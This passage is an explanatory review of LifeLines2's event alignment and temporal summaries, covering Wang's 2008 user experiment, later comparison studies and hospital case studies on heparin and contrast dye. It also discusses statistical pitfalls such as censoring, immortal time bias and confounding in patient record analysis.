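
They also make records harder to search. To find asthma followed by pneumonia, a program can take the earliest asthma event and look for any later pneumonia. The search is harder if there must be no steroids in between. Suppose a patient has asthma in January, steroids in February, asthma again in March and pneumonia in April. The steroids rule out the January attack, so the program has to go back and try the March one, which fits. Wang designed a search algorithm for LifeLines2 that handles such cases. It keeps each type of event in a separate list, sorted by time, and jumps quickly to the next relevant event.

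The rule about later time stamps matters because shared time stamps can be common in hospital data. In one set of heart attack records that Wang obtained, 93,610 of the 196,581 events had the same time stamp as another event. In a set of kidney test results, only 16 of 32,134 did. An analyst would need to know how common shared time stamps are in a data set before trusting a sequence filter. Relaxing the rule would let patient 103 through, but it would also treat a tie as evidence that the asthma came first.

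The session logs show that people used alignment at least once in 87% of sessions, filtering in 68% and ranking in 42%. Filtering had the most uses overall, with 2,564, compared with 1,680 for alignment and 260 for ranking. Wang concluded that ranking was not vital. Some of the sessions were his own work with doctors, so the logs partly reflect his habits as the program's designer.

### What was new about the alignment

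Demographers were aligning life histories long before LifeLines2. They have used Lexis diagrams since the nineteenth century, usually with calendar time along one axis, age along the other, and each life drawn as a diagonal line. Age is time relative to a sentinel event, birth, so a reader can compare what happened to different people at 30. But the diagram's zero is fixed, so a demographer who wants to compare lives from the date of marriage has to draw another diagram.

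ExperiScope, a 2007 tool for studying how people use computer interfaces, gave users more freedom by letting them choose the points at which to align an experiment's records. But Wang and colleagues note that users had to specify those points by hand in every record. Doing this is practical for a handful of records but not for thousands.

In LifeLines2, the user states a rule once, such as "first pneumonia", and the program finds the matching event in each record. The user can change the rule with one menu choice. Wang and colleagues claim that their alignment is more general than earlier forms because it follows from the data and the user can change it at any time, though they don't claim to have invented alignment. They also claim that nobody had previously measured how much alignment helps.

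The arrow keys let analysts switch from one sentinel event to the next, and Wang saw some of them do this while watching whether the pattern of other events changed. This can reveal something unexpected, but with 20 types of event to align on and 19 others to watch each time, there are 380 combinations, and a few will probably look striking by chance. A pattern found this way needs testing on other records.

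### When records move at different speeds

Alignment shifts each record in time by a single amount, so it can line up the records at only one moment. Other events line up only to the extent that the records progress at the same pace.

Suppose two patients catch pneumonia and go to hospital. The first goes home after 9 days and the second after 40, and each has an asthma attack two days after going home. With pneumonia at zero, the attacks are at +11 and +42 and appear to have nothing to do with each other. In general, if an event always comes *d* days after a second milestone, its position relative to the first milestone is

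(*m*₂ − *m*₁) + *d*,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the times of the two milestones. Even when *d* is the same for everyone, the events are as scattered as the gaps between the milestones. Aligning on the day each patient went home puts both attacks at +2, but the pneumonias then move to −9 and −40. The user can switch between the two views but can't have both at once.

One solution is to fix two milestones in place and stretch or squeeze the time between them. In *Sequence Braiding*, Di Bartolomeo, Zhang and colleagues describe IDMVis, an earlier tool for diabetes data that aligns records on two events and can rescale the timeline in between. The simplest way is to replace each time *t* with (*t* − *m*₁) / (*m*₂ − *m*₁), which puts the first milestone, *m*₁, at 0 and the second, *m*₂, at 1 in every record. A day in hospital then fills 11% of the space between the milestones for the first patient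 and 2.5% for the second. The stages are easy to compare, but a reader can no longer judge durations by eye.

Wang had considered something similar for LifeLines2, squeezing a whole sequence of events into the white band, but warned that this could mislead analysts about how long things took. He preferred to start with an ordinary alignment on one event of the sequence and let the user add a second, so that time would be distorted only if the user chose it.

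In *Analyzing Time Attributes in Temporal Event Sequences*, Magallanes, van Gemeren and colleagues (2019) instead line up the order of events on several events that the user picks, and show durations separately. Their data came from a rheumatology clinic in Sheffield, where staff log each stage of a patient's visit, such as checking in, waiting, seeing the consultant and having blood taken. A year of logs contained 26,455 sequences but only 161 different orders of events. The display shows the most common orders, with similar ones next to each other.

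Each event in this display can expand into a box summarising all its occurrences. The box's width shows the range of durations, with divisions at the quartiles, and each dot inside represents a patient. Consultation boxes can line up even if some patients waited five minutes and others an hour. With this view, Magallanes and colleagues noticed that consultations were considerably longer when nobody had recorded the patient's height and weight. The clinic's staff explained that these patients had come for longer procedures, such as drug infusions, rather than ordinary appointments.

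In this clinic, the aim was to study differences in pace, and the boxes show them. The method needs logs that record waiting as an event with a duration. The asthma records have no event covering the 17 days between patient 101's last attack and the pneumonia, so the display would have no box for that period. The display also leaves out the rarer orders of events, so it is poorly suited to finding a patient whose visit went wrong in an unusual way.

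*Sequence Braiding* goes furthest and aligns on every event at once. It uses a method from genetics, where researchers compare strands of DNA by inserting gaps until matching parts line up. The main example is a diary of meals and blood sugar from a child with type 1 diabetes. Take three days from such a diary:

- breakfast, lunch, snack, dinner
- lunch, dinner, snack
- breakfast, snack, snack

The program looks for the shortest sequence that contains all three in order, which is breakfast, lunch, snack, dinner, snack. Each event in this sequence becomes a column. Each day is a line that runs from left to right and skips the columns for events that didn't happen that day. In a controlled comparison with IDMVis, Di Bartolomeo and colleagues found that people understood general patterns and trends faster with the braided display and made a similar number of errors.

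The columns keep the order of events but not the time between them. A snack one hour after lunch and a snack five hours after lunch can appear in the same place. This may not matter much to someone who wants to know which meals tend to follow high blood sugar, but it would remove the most important information for the question about asthma, because an attack 17 days before pneumonia and an attack 273 days before it could be in the same column.

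## The 2008 experiment on whether alignment helps

To test whether alignment helps, Wang and colleagues timed 20 people answering the same questions with two versions of LifeLines2. One version had aligning, ranking and filtering. The other had only ranking and filtering but was otherwise identical.

### Student records in place of patients

Doctors and nurses have little time for experiments, so Wang and colleagues made up records of graduate students and recruited students, faculty and staff who knew how graduate school works. The records contained point events such as signing up for a class, submitting a paper, proposing a dissertation, defending it and applying for a job. Medical experts confirmed that the experiment's questions resembled ones a medical researcher would ask. But the data were probably much cleaner than hospital records, since a student normally proposes a dissertation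 once, on a known day.

Each session began with 15 minutes of demonstration and practice. The order of the two versions varied between participants so that practice would not favour either one. Each version used different records so that nobody could reuse an answer. Participants read each question and decided how to tackle it before the data appeared and the timer started. Wang adds in his dissertation that everyone received $10, and the person with the most correct answers received another $10. Speed counted only as a tie-breaker, which gave people a reason to be careful.

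### Four questions about graduate students

| Task | Question | Time with alignment | Mistakes with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many students submitted a paper within a month after their proposal? (5 records) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 2 | The same question (20 records, over a longer period) | 65% faster | Fewer and smaller |
| 3 | How many students published at least three papers between proposal and defence? | 2.9% difference, not significant | Possibly fewer |
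| 4 | What occurred most often within a month of a student's first paper submission? | 62% faster | No significant difference |

In Task 1 all five records fitted on the screen, and people could answer without touching the controls. Wang and colleagues still expected alignment to save some time. The averages were better with alignment, but the difference could have been due to chance, and an experiment with 20 people could easily miss a small saving.

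Task 2 required a lot of zooming, panning and scrolling. Without alignment, most participants used a sequence filter. A filter for "proposal, then paper" removes students who never submitted a paper after proposing, but the user still has to check whether each remaining student submitted one less than a month after the proposal. Alignment puts every proposal at time zero, so the month after it occupies the same strip of the screen in every record.

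Task 2 had both more records and a longer time span than Task 1, so the experiment can't show which difference made alignment worthwhile. Alignment might help with five records scattered over ten years but not with 20 that fit in one view.

Task 3 asks about the period between two events, but alignment can fix only one of them. More than two-thirds of the participants aligned on the proposal and added a filter. Nobody aligned on the defence alone, which Wang and colleagues considered the most effective technique. LifeLines2 drops records that lack the sentinel event, and a student must propose before defending, so aligning on the defence would have left only students with both events. Aligning on the proposal also kept students who were still writing. The participants all knew the order of the two events but had too little practice to see how to use it.

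Task 4 came closest to real exploration, because participants didn't know which type of event they were looking for. All but one used alignment when it was available. Without it, most filtered for paper submissions, while seven searched by eye without filtering or ranking.

Even so, Task 4 specified the period around the first paper submission, just as Tasks 1 and 2 specified the period after the proposal. The experiment therefore measured how much time alignment saves once somebody has picked a sensible sentinel event, but not how long people take to find one or how far a bad choice can mislead them. This is a serious gap for anyone hoping to use alignment on agent runs, where picking the event may be most of the work.

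Participants also may not have needed a display at all. A short script could answer Task 2 exactly by subtracting each student's proposal date from the dates of their papers, then counting the students with a result between 0 and 30 days. It could do the same for 20,000 students. A display is more useful when nobody has yet worked out what to count, and only Task 4 comes close to that.

### What "65% faster" measures

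Wang and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the percentages, so "65% faster" could mean two things. Suppose a task takes 100 seconds without alignment. With alignment, it would take 35 seconds if the time falls by 65%, or about 61 seconds (100 / 1.65) if people work 1.65 times as fast. The first reading seems more likely because the experiment compared completion times.

Wang and colleagues report a 61% speed improvement for complex tasks in their abstract and "up to a 60% improvement" in their conclusion, but the two significant results were 65% and 62%. The discrepancy is too small to affect the argument, though the figures for individual tasks are better to quote.

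The late start of the timer matters more. If someone plans for 60 seconds and then works for 100, cutting the work to 35 seconds reduces the total from 160 to 95 seconds, a saving of 41% rather than 65%. The saving would be smaller still if the extra control made people plan for longer. Starting the timer after planning was a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the display, but hospital analysts and reviewers of agent runs also spend time planning.

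Twenty participants were enough to detect an effect this large because each person did the tasks with and without alignment, and so served as their own comparison. The *p*-values for time were below 0.0001 in Tasks 2 and 4.

The results for errors are much less reliable. Wang and colleagues set their threshold at *p* = 0.05, yet they treat the lower error rate in Task 3 as partial support for their hypothesis at *p* < 0.1. There are also inconsistencies between the text and the figure captions. The difference in error rate in Task 2 is reported at *p* < 0.02 in the text but *p* < 0.01 in the caption. The difference in error size in Task 3 is reported as not significant in the text but as significant at *p* < 0.1 in the caption.

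The experiment made 17 comparisons of time, error rate and error size, including those from two further tasks on a different feature. Even if nothing had any effect, about one of the 17 p-values would fall below 0.05 on average. A strict correction divides that threshold by 17, lowering it to about 0.003. The two time results easily meet the stricter threshold, but the bounds reported for mistakes don't show that any of those results do.

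### Ratings from people who had met the designer

Participants rated alignment for Tasks 1 to 4 on a scale of 1 to 9. It averaged 8.3 for being helpful and 7.95 for making them faster, although it made them significantly faster in only two of the four tasks. One participant found scrolling "a big distraction" that alignment largely removed. Another noticed that he was lining up the records in his head when he used the version without alignment.

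The comments are more informative than the scores, because Wang had built the program, demonstrated it to the participants and run the sessions himself. In 450 interviews in Bangalore, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (*“Yours is better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI*, 2012) found that people were about 2.5 times more likely to prefer a technology if they believed the interviewer had developed it.

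Novelty can have a similar effect. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, gave 48 people pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and chatbots that worked identically but were labelled "old" and "new". Up to 77% preferred the one labelled "new". Performance changed less, though people missed 9.7% fewer targets with the "new" mouse. Participants in the 2008 experiment could presumably tell that the version with an extra control was the new idea. This could have raised the ratings and perhaps improved accuracy a little, but it is unlikely to have produced the time savings in Tasks 2 and 4.

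The designers also wrote the questions, and alignment is well suited to questions about what happens within a month of some event. In their favour, they included a task on which they expected alignment to help less, and they published several results that contradicted their hypotheses. The least favourable of these results concerned a second feature of LifeLines2.

### Intervals of validity

Wang and colleagues added intervals of validity to remind users that a condition drawn as a point may last for years. These are thin lines that extend before and after an event to show how long the condition may have lasted. The user sets both lengths for each type of event. In Wang's example, the line for an asthma diagnosis starts four days before it and ends two weeks after. For a lifelong condition such as diabetes, the line can continue forever.

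Two further tasks tested the lines. Participants had alignment throughout, but saw the lines only half the time:

- **Task 5:** If a class lasts three months, how many students proposed while they were taking a class?
- **Task 6:** If preparing a proposal also takes two months, how many students were preparing one while taking a class?

Let *c* be the date of signing up for a class and *p* the date of the proposal, both in months. In Task 5 the user looks for students with *p* − *c* between 0 and 3. In Task 6 the class runs from *c* to *c* + 3 and the preparation from *p* − 2 to *p*. The two periods overlap when *p* − 2 is less than *c* + 3 and *p* is greater than *c*, so *p* − *c* must be between 0 and 5. The lines let users simply see whether the periods overlap, instead of having to work out that a class can begin almost five months before the proposal and still count. Wang and colleagues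 therefore expected the lines to help in both tasks, and to help more in Task 6.

The lines made no significant difference to completion time in either task, and their effects on mistakes differed between the tasks. In Task 5, which was easy, people made fewer and smaller mistakes *without* the lines (*p* < 0.05). In Task 6, they were less likely to make a mistake with the lines, by a margin of 30%, but this result (*p* < 0.1) did not meet the experiment's threshold for significance.

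One participant's explanation for Task 5 was that when she could see the lines, she relied on them and was less inclined to zoom in and check. Wang points out that a difference of a few pixels can then lead to a wrong answer. If five years of records fill a screen 1,000 pixels wide, each pixel covers almost two days, so a proposal two days after the end of a class appears about one pixel past the end of the line. Someone without the lines would probably zoom in to check.

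A simpler explanation for the lack of any time saving may be that alignment had already provided most of the help the lines were meant to give. Every participant chose to use alignment in both tasks. With all the proposals aligned at zero, Task 5 becomes a search for classes that began in the three months before zero, and Task 6 becomes a search in the five months before zero.

Participants nevertheless rated the lines 7.85 for helpfulness and 7.55 for speed. Wang concludes that people can feel faster without being faster. Readers should therefore also be cautious about the 8.3 rating for alignment.

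### Four medical professionals

The questions in Tasks 5 and 6 stated how long everything lasted, so the experiment couldn't test whether the lines remind people of a duration they might forget. Wang and colleagues looked at this in separate sessions with a nurse, a physician and two faculty members from a nursing school. The four, none of whom had helped develop LifeLines2, thought aloud as they examined real patient records with the patients' identities removed.

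The first set contained 11 patients with asthma who had taken steroids. Some also had rheumatoid arthritis or another condition that might explain the prescription. The four professionals had to choose patients for an imaginary study of people who took steroids *for asthma*, first without the lines and then with them. The line lasted four months after a diagnosis of asthma, about two weeks after pneumonia, and indefinitely after rheumatoid arthritis.

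Without the lines, most of the professionals found each steroid prescription and looked for the closest event before it. If that event was an asthma diagnosis within the previous few months, they tended to assume the steroid was for asthma. None of them paid much attention to the possibility of long-lasting rheumatism.

With the lines, the professionals changed some of their choices. Wang and colleagues expected the reminder about arthritis to lead people to choose fewer patients, but two of the four chose more, because a steroid prescription that had seemed unexplained now fell on the four-month line of an earlier asthma diagnosis. The records didn't include the reasons for the prescriptions, so nobody could check who was right, and there is no evidence that the lines improved the professionals' judgement.

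Two of the four also read the lines as certain durations rather than possible ones. This is a worse mistake than forgetting a duration, because a reader who sees a four-month line may believe that the asthma's length was recorded, when a single point may still have left them wondering about it. A physician had suggested four months as a typical length, and the researchers had applied it to every patient. Two of the professionals disliked having somebody else set the lengths, although they would have accepted lines they had set themselves.

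Part of the problem may have been that a plain line doesn't look uncertain. In *An Evaluation of Temporal and Categorical Uncertainty on Timelines*, Potter, Le and colleagues tested two alternatives with 81 people, using timelines of a person's day in which the duration of some activities was uncertain. Participants answered more accurately when the uncertain stretches were faded than when they were dashed. Slightly more of those interviewed in person preferred the dashes, so the preferred design was again not the one people read more accurately.

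Wang later moved the intervals of validity deeper into the program's menus. He had shown them to the physicians and hospital administrators who used LifeLines2 in his later case studies, but no one discussed using the intervals to help with the data. The University of Maryland project page also acknowledges the confusion the intervals caused.

Alignment fared better in these sessions. Given records of patients who had both asthma and pneumonia, all four professionals quickly aligned or filtered them to look for an overall pattern. They liked being able to zoom in once and then just scroll down. However, Wang had shown them how to align, rank and filter. Only one of the four worked out the controls alone according to the 2008 paper, but all four did according to his dissertation.

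The four participants received less guidance with the third set, which contained 45 patients with heart problems. When asked what most often accompanied a heart attack, two of them quickly aligned the records on heart attacks and found that it was coronary atherosclerosis, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart. The result is reassuring but not new, since this narrowing is the usual cause of heart attacks. The other two did not align the records right away, even though the question named the event and they had just seen how the feature worked.

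Wang noticed that the display encouraged people to tell stories. One of the professionals saw that a patient had pneumonia every autumn and concluded that the patient was probably elderly and fell ill each flu season. One year the patient received a steroid and no asthma followed, so she inferred that a doctor had prescribed it as a precaution. Her reasoning was intelligent and could be correct, but nothing in the record confirms the patient's age or the doctor's intention. A reviewer reading a log could construct an equally convincing explanation for an agent's behaviour that the log doesn't confirm.

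### A later test that found no benefit

Zhang, Di Bartolomeo and colleagues (2019) tested alignment again in *Evaluating Alignment Approaches in Superimposed Time-Series and Temporal Event-Sequence Visualizations*, using IDMVis, their own tool for diabetes data. Each row showed one day, with triangles for meals and coloured dots for blood sugar. Online participants answered questions such as how many days had a high blood sugar reading within two hours after breakfast. Some saw the days on an ordinary clock axis, some saw them aligned on one meal, and others on two meals.

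Aligning on one meal didn't make people significantly more accurate on questions about the hours before or after a meal. With only three days on the screen, alignment made them slower, taking 45 seconds instead of 31. With 14 days, there was no significant difference in time.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this seems to contradict the 2008 result. They point out that their display was more cluttered, with blood sugar readings and meals drawn in the same space, and that the diabetes questions may have been harder. Another likely reason is that people eat breakfast at roughly the same time each day, so the breakfasts were already close together on the clock axis before they were aligned, whereas dissertation proposals can be years apart.

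The two studies' results are more consistent for questions about what happens between two events. In Task 3 of the 2008 experiment, alignment on one event saved almost no time. Zhang and colleagues asked on how many days blood sugar stayed high for at least three readings in a row between breakfast and lunch. With 14 days on the screen, 25% of people answered correctly without alignment, 11% with alignment on one meal, and 71% with both meals aligned at fixed positions. But aligning on two meals lowered accuracy when the question was how long the longest gap between lunch and dinner had lasted. On the clock axis, 88% answered correctly, compared with 36% when the program had stretched every gap to the same width.

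These percentages come from small groups. Zhang and colleagues had calculated that they needed 108 participants, but they excluded 46 who appeared to have rushed, leaving 14 to 18 people in each group. The 11% is two people out of 18. The study could therefore easily have missed a modest benefit from aligning on one meal, though probably not one as large as Wang and colleagues had found with 20 student records.

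## Heparin and contrast dye: counting events around the aligned moment

Alignment saved people a lot of time with 20 student records, but a hospital data set can hold several thousand, and someone still has to scroll through them all and guess at the overall pattern. In 2009, Wang and colleagues added the temporal summary, a histogram that shares the time axis of the records above it. Once the user aligns the records on a sentinel event, each bar counts the events in one day, week or month before or after it.

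### What a bar counts

The user chooses up to three types of event and one of three ways to count them. LifeLines2 stacks the types in different colours. Suppose a group has three patients and, on the day after a scan, one has three high blood test results, another has one and the third has none.

| Count | Calculation | Height of the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 3 + 1 + 0 | 4 |
| Records | Patients with at least one high result | 2 |
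| Events per record | 4 events ÷ 3 patients in the group | 1.33 |

One very sick patient tested every few hours can inflate the count of events. The count of records avoids this problem, but its daily bars can't be summed to get a weekly count, because a patient with high results on Monday and Tuesday appears in both daily bars and only once in the weekly bar. LifeLines2 changes the time span each bar covers as the user zooms, so the same data can look different at another scale. The number of events per record can be used to compare groups of different sizes.

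Users also select a stretch of time here by drawing a box over the bars. The sequence filter could not specify a limit such as "within two weeks".

### Kidney injury after contrast dye

The contrast dye used in some scans can make some patients' kidneys work less well, usually within 14 days. The reaction can be fatal if nobody notices it. Doctors watch for it by measuring creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. The Washington Hospital Center's database had no entry for the reaction, so Wang and the hospital's physicians looked for it in the pattern of test results.

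When 3,598 patients were aligned on their first contrast dye, high creatinine results were most frequent close to time zero, when the dye was given. Either the patients' kidneys were worse around the time of the scan or doctors were testing them more often. Adding the normal and low results to the bars pointed to more testing, because those results also became more frequent near zero. For example, if 4 of 20 tests are high ten days before the dye and 20 of 100 are high the day after, the bar for high results is five times as tall, but the share of high results is 20% on both days.

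The team then narrowed the group in several steps.

| Condition | Patients left |
|---|---|
| Had contrast dye | 3,598 |
| Fewer than four high results before the first dye | 3,379 |
| A high result within two weeks after any dye | 792 |
| A normal result, no high result between it and the dye, then a high result | 157 |
| More than two high results | 84 |

The physicians suggested the second condition because patients with many earlier high results probably had chronic kidney disease. For the third, the team aligned on every use of the dye, making a copy of the patient's record for each use. The physicians found that almost 90% of the remaining 792 patients didn't show the expected pattern, so they asked that patients also have a normal result before the dye.

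In the group of 157, high results peaked on the third day after the dye. In all the earlier groups they had declined steadily after it, and Wang and colleagues took the new peak as a sign that the search was going in the right direction. The filter made part of this change inevitable. It required a period without high results before the dye and at least one high result after it, so the bars had to jump around zero. Aligning on an unrelated event, such as a haircut, and filtering in the same way would also produce a jump. The timing of the peak is better evidence than the jump, because the filter doesn't determine which day has the most high results. But a hospital that usually repeats the test on the third day could get a peak then for that reason alone.

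The final 84 patients are 2.3% of those who had the dye, which the physicians found agreed with published figures for a large hospital. The match supports the number, but it can't show that these are the right 84 people. The last condition nearly halves the figure, which would otherwise be 4.4%.

### Low platelets after heparin

Heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, causes heparin-induced thrombocytopenia in 0.5% to 10% of patients. This condition is a sharp fall in platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. The platelet count usually drops by more than half, five to nine days after the first dose. A quick antibody test is right about 98% of the time when negative but only about 25% of the time when positive. A better test takes another five to seven days, which is too long to wait, so hospitals treat everyone who tests positive on the quick test as if they had the condition.

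An earlier study of 22 patients had found that the condition lengthened a hospital stay by at least 14.5 days. Physicians at the Washington Hospital Center wanted to know whether it also lengthened stays among their own intensive care patients. Of the 841 patients who had the antibody test in 2008, 450 had been in intensive care and received heparin. Among these, 93 tested positive and 357 did not.

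The sentinel event was each patient's first admission to intensive care, and the bars counted discharges, with separate colours for patients who left alive and those who died. Raw counts could not be compared directly because one group was almost four times the size of the other. Using events per record, the physicians could see that more than 80% of the group of 357 had left within a month, while discharges in the group of 93 were more spread out. Wang and colleagues concluded that patients with a positive test tended to stay longer. They based this on the shapes of the two histograms and reported neither an average stay nor a statistical test.

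If a positive result is right only a quarter of the time, about 23 of the 93 patients had the condition. The team therefore tried two narrower groups. The first contained 63 patients whose platelets were normal until they received heparin, then fell, and who then tested positive. The second contained the 20 of these whose positive result came five to nine days after their first heparin. The physicians expected longer hospital stays as the groups came closer to true cases. The group of 63 did have longer stays, but the group of 20 did not fit the pattern, partly because more of its patients died in the first month, which ended their stays early. With only 20 patients, each one also accounts for five percentage points.

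The team also compared the number of platelet tests per patient. Patients with a positive antibody test had far more tests than those with a negative one, but the two narrower groups had about as many as the full group of 93. Wang and colleagues explain that the hospital monitored everyone with a positive result equally carefully. This also affects the finding about length of stay, because around 70 of the 93 patients probably received precautions against a condition they didn't have, which may have kept some of them in hospital.

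The physician who led the study, Vikramjit Mukherjee, had previously organised patient records in spreadsheets and reviewed each one by hand. He believed narrowing the group in LifeLines2 first could save him tens of hours. For that purpose, the histograms only need to help him find records worth reading, but using them as evidence about heparin or contrast dye is riskier.

### Records that stop early

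Suppose pneumonia has no effect on asthma, and 100 patients have an average of 20 asthma attacks a month between them, both before and after their first pneumonia. Some patients move away, and others caught pneumonia shortly before the hospital extracted the data, so the later months after pneumonia have fewer records to count.

| Month after pneumonia | Records still under observation | Attacks | Attacks ÷ all 100 records | Attacks ÷ records under observation |
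|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 60 | 12 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 30 | 6 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

The bars fall by 70% over the year, and an analyst might conclude that asthma improves after pneumonia. Choosing events per record in LifeLines2 wouldn't help, because it divides every bar by the number of records in the group. Each bar should instead be divided by the number of patients whose attacks that month would have been recorded. The bars before the pneumonia have the same problem when patients joined the hospital at different times before it.

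Epidemiologists call this problem censoring, meaning that observation of a patient stops while the patient's life goes on. They deal with it by giving each person a start date and an end date. *Associations between primary care recorded cannabis use and mental ill health*, a study of British general practice records, follows each patient from an index date, which is much like a sentinel event, to an exit date. The exit date is the earliest of the end of the study, the last data from the practice, a transfer to another practice, death, or the illness under study. The LifeLines2 file format lists only events, so a patient who has moved away looks the same as one who has stayed healthy. An analyst would need to find exit dates elsewhere and calculate the rates outside the program.

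Dividing by the number of remaining records works if the patients who leave resemble those who stay. In hospitals they often don't, because people go home when they get better. Suppose 100 patients have a creatinine test every day. Twenty have damaged kidneys and always get a high result, while the other 80 always get a normal one. On the first day, 20% of the results are high. If the 80 patients with normal results have gone home by the tenth day, 100% are high, although nobody's kidneys have changed. Plotting the 20 long-stay patients separately would show that their results were just as high on the first day.

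### Patients without the sentinel event

The histogram also leaves out the patients whom alignment drops. Two hospitals might each have 1,000 asthma patients. In each, 100 of them catch pneumonia, and 60 of those 100 had an asthma attack in the month before.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia patients with an attack in the month before | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Other patients with an attack in a comparable month | 540 of 900 (60%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
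| Patients with an attack who then caught pneumonia | 60 of 600 (10%) | 60 of 150 (40%) |
| Patients without an attack who caught pneumonia | 40 of 400 (10%) | 40 of 850 (4.7%) |

In the first hospital, patients who have had an asthma attack are no more likely to get pneumonia than other patients, while in the second they are more than eight times as likely. The bars for the month before pneumonia could still be identical in both hospitals, because the display includes only the first row of the table.

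The second row requires a "comparable month" for people who never had pneumonia and so have no date to count from. Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when they compare patients who start a drug with patients who never do. *The Impact of Urate‐Lowering Therapy in Post‐Myocardial Infarction Patients* examines people who took a drug that lowers uric acid after a heart attack. The study matched each of them with up to six people who didn't take the drug and whose first heart attack had a matching date. If someone started the drug 200 days after the heart attack, counting for the matched patients also began 200 days after theirs. The study left out anyone whose follow-up had ended by then. The final comparison had 1,351 patients who took the drug and 6,007 who did not.

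The last exclusion prevents immortal time bias. A patient who starts a drug 200 days after a heart attack must have survived those 200 days. If 10 of 100 untreated patients die during that period and the study counts from the heart attack, all ten deaths fall in the untreated group, and the drug looks beneficial even if it does nothing. Counting from day 200 in both groups removes these early deaths from the comparison.

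Researchers can also match on calendar dates. *Immortal time bias for life-long conditions in retrospective observational studies* describes matching each person with an intellectual disability to ten people without one by the date they entered the study. Without this step, the comparison group tended to enter earlier. Another method assigns comparison patients random dates drawn from the distribution of dates in the treated group. *Addressing immortal time bias in precision medicine* describes recent simulations in which this removed only part of the bias, especially when the outcome was rare. One possible reason is that a random date is unrelated to how ill the patient was at the time, whereas a doctor usually has a reason for starting treatment on a particular day.

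The heparin study has a related weakness. *Common mistakes in biostatistics* recommends assigning people to groups using only what is known at the time. In the heparin study, time starts at admission to intensive care, but the groups depend on a test result that may come a week later. Suppose two equally ill patients receive heparin on the day they enter intensive care, and one goes home after four days and the other after twelve. Only the second is still in hospital when a positive result could arrive, five to nine days after the first dose. A group selected for such results will contain few short stays, whatever heparin does. All 841 patients had an antibody test, so the comparison between the 93 and the 357 is less vulnerable to this problem than comparisons using the two narrower groups. Aligning both groups on the date of the test result and counting days in hospital from there would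 be fairer still.

LifeLines2 can display a comparison group if the analyst prepares one, for example by adding a "reference date" to the records of patients without pneumonia. Wang used a similar method to look for extra heart attacks after daylight saving clock changes. He added the dates of the changes to 9,361 patient records as if they were medical events and aligned the records on those dates.

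The clock-change study also shows why an expected number is useful. Heart attacks rose in the first few days after the changes, but the histogram had other rises much like it. Following an earlier Swedish study, Wang used a spreadsheet to compare each day of the week after a change with the same weekday two weeks before and two weeks after. Heart attacks were about 22% more frequent in the week after the spring change than in the week after the autumn one. Wang's figure is best treated as a rough check, since the Swedish study had roughly a hundred times as much data.

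### Repeated, late and mislabelled entries

Suppose ten patients each had one heart attack that was recorded on three consecutive days, a kind of repetition Wang and colleagues had warned about. If an analyst aligns the records on the first entry, the histogram shows ten heart attacks on each of days 0, 1 and 2, as if every patient had two more attacks within 48 hours. Counting patients instead of entries doesn't fix the daily bars, because each patient still appears once a day, but a single bar covering all three days would correctly count ten patients. The analyst could also treat all entries within a week as one attack, but this would miss any real second attack in that week.

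Alignment makes some errors easier to find. While preparing the heparin study, Wang and the physicians aligned the records on death and counted prescriptions. Seven patients had apparently received drugs after they died. These prescriptions were all dated within an hour of the death, so the team assumed that the drug database had recorded them late. They eventually found better data.

A delay of an hour hardly matters when the question concerns a period of five to nine days, but it can reverse the order of events that are close together. If a nurse gives a drug at 10:00, the patient has a reaction at 10:30 and the database records the drug at 10:50, the reaction appears to come 20 minutes before the drug. Few errors are as obvious as a prescription for a dead patient, so the seven cases are probably more useful as evidence about the reliability of the other time stamps than as information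 about those seven patients.

An event can also have the right time stamp but a misleading label. In an earlier attempt at the heparin study, the data contained 12 types of "heparin". One was a flush, a small amount that keeps a catheter open, which the physicians didn't want to count as a dose. They knew about flushes but remembered them only when they saw in LifeLines2 that platelets behaved very differently after different kinds of heparin. Suppose 60 of 100 heparin entries are flushes with no effect on platelets, and platelets fall after 4 of the 40 real doses. The rate after real doses is 10%, but an analyst who counts every entry gets 4%.

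### Order and cause

Even with accurate time stamps, complete records and a comparison group, kidney injury could follow contrast dye without being caused by it, because doctors order scans for people who are already ill. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 200 are severely ill. Kidney injury affects 20% of the severely ill and 2.5% of the others, and the dye doesn't change either rate.

| | Had contrast dye | Did not |
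|---|---|---|
| Severely ill patients | 160, of whom 32 have kidney injury | 40, of whom 8 do |
| Other patients | 40, of whom 1 does | 760, of whom 19 do |
| Total with kidney injury | 33 of 200 (16.5%) | 27 of 800 (3.4%) |

Kidney injury is almost five times as common among patients who had the dye. All 33 injuries could come after the scan, and aligning the records would produce a convincing row of high creatinine results to the right of zero. The difference disappears only when the analyst compares patients who were equally ill beforehand.

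A professor at Wang and colleagues' university used LifeLines2 to compare doctoral students who had worked as teaching assistants for at least four semesters with those who had done so for three or fewer. The first group took about a year longer to advance to candidacy, when students can begin the dissertation in earnest. Wang and colleagues note that the teaching could have caused the delay or been "merely a symptom", and that it is hard to tell which.

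The pattern also has a simpler explanation. A student who advances after three semesters cannot have taught for four, so slow students are more likely to end up in the first group even if teaching takes no time. A fairer comparison would divide students by how much they had taught by a fixed point, such as the end of their second year, and then measure how much longer each group took to advance. The data also left out students who had graduated or dropped out, because the department kept only the records of current students. Wang and colleagues describe the results as preliminary for this reason.

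The professor also aligned the students on the first time an annual review marked them as a concern. More than 70% no longer had such a mark a year later, but they might have recovered without the review. If every student had a one in five chance of a bad year, regardless of the year before, 80% of those marked in one year would recover by the next. To find out whether the review works, the department would need to compare them with similar students who had a bad year and received no review.

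In the earlier heparin study, Wang reviewed the records with the physicians after about four months of preparing the data and adapting LifeLines2. They realised that a patient's platelets could fall after heparin for too many reasons besides a reaction to the drug, and they weren't sure which further data would distinguish the causes. They put the study on hold until they had a more focused question, which became the 2009 study of intensive care patients.

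## Patients moved to intensive care within a day: LifeLines2 in hospital use

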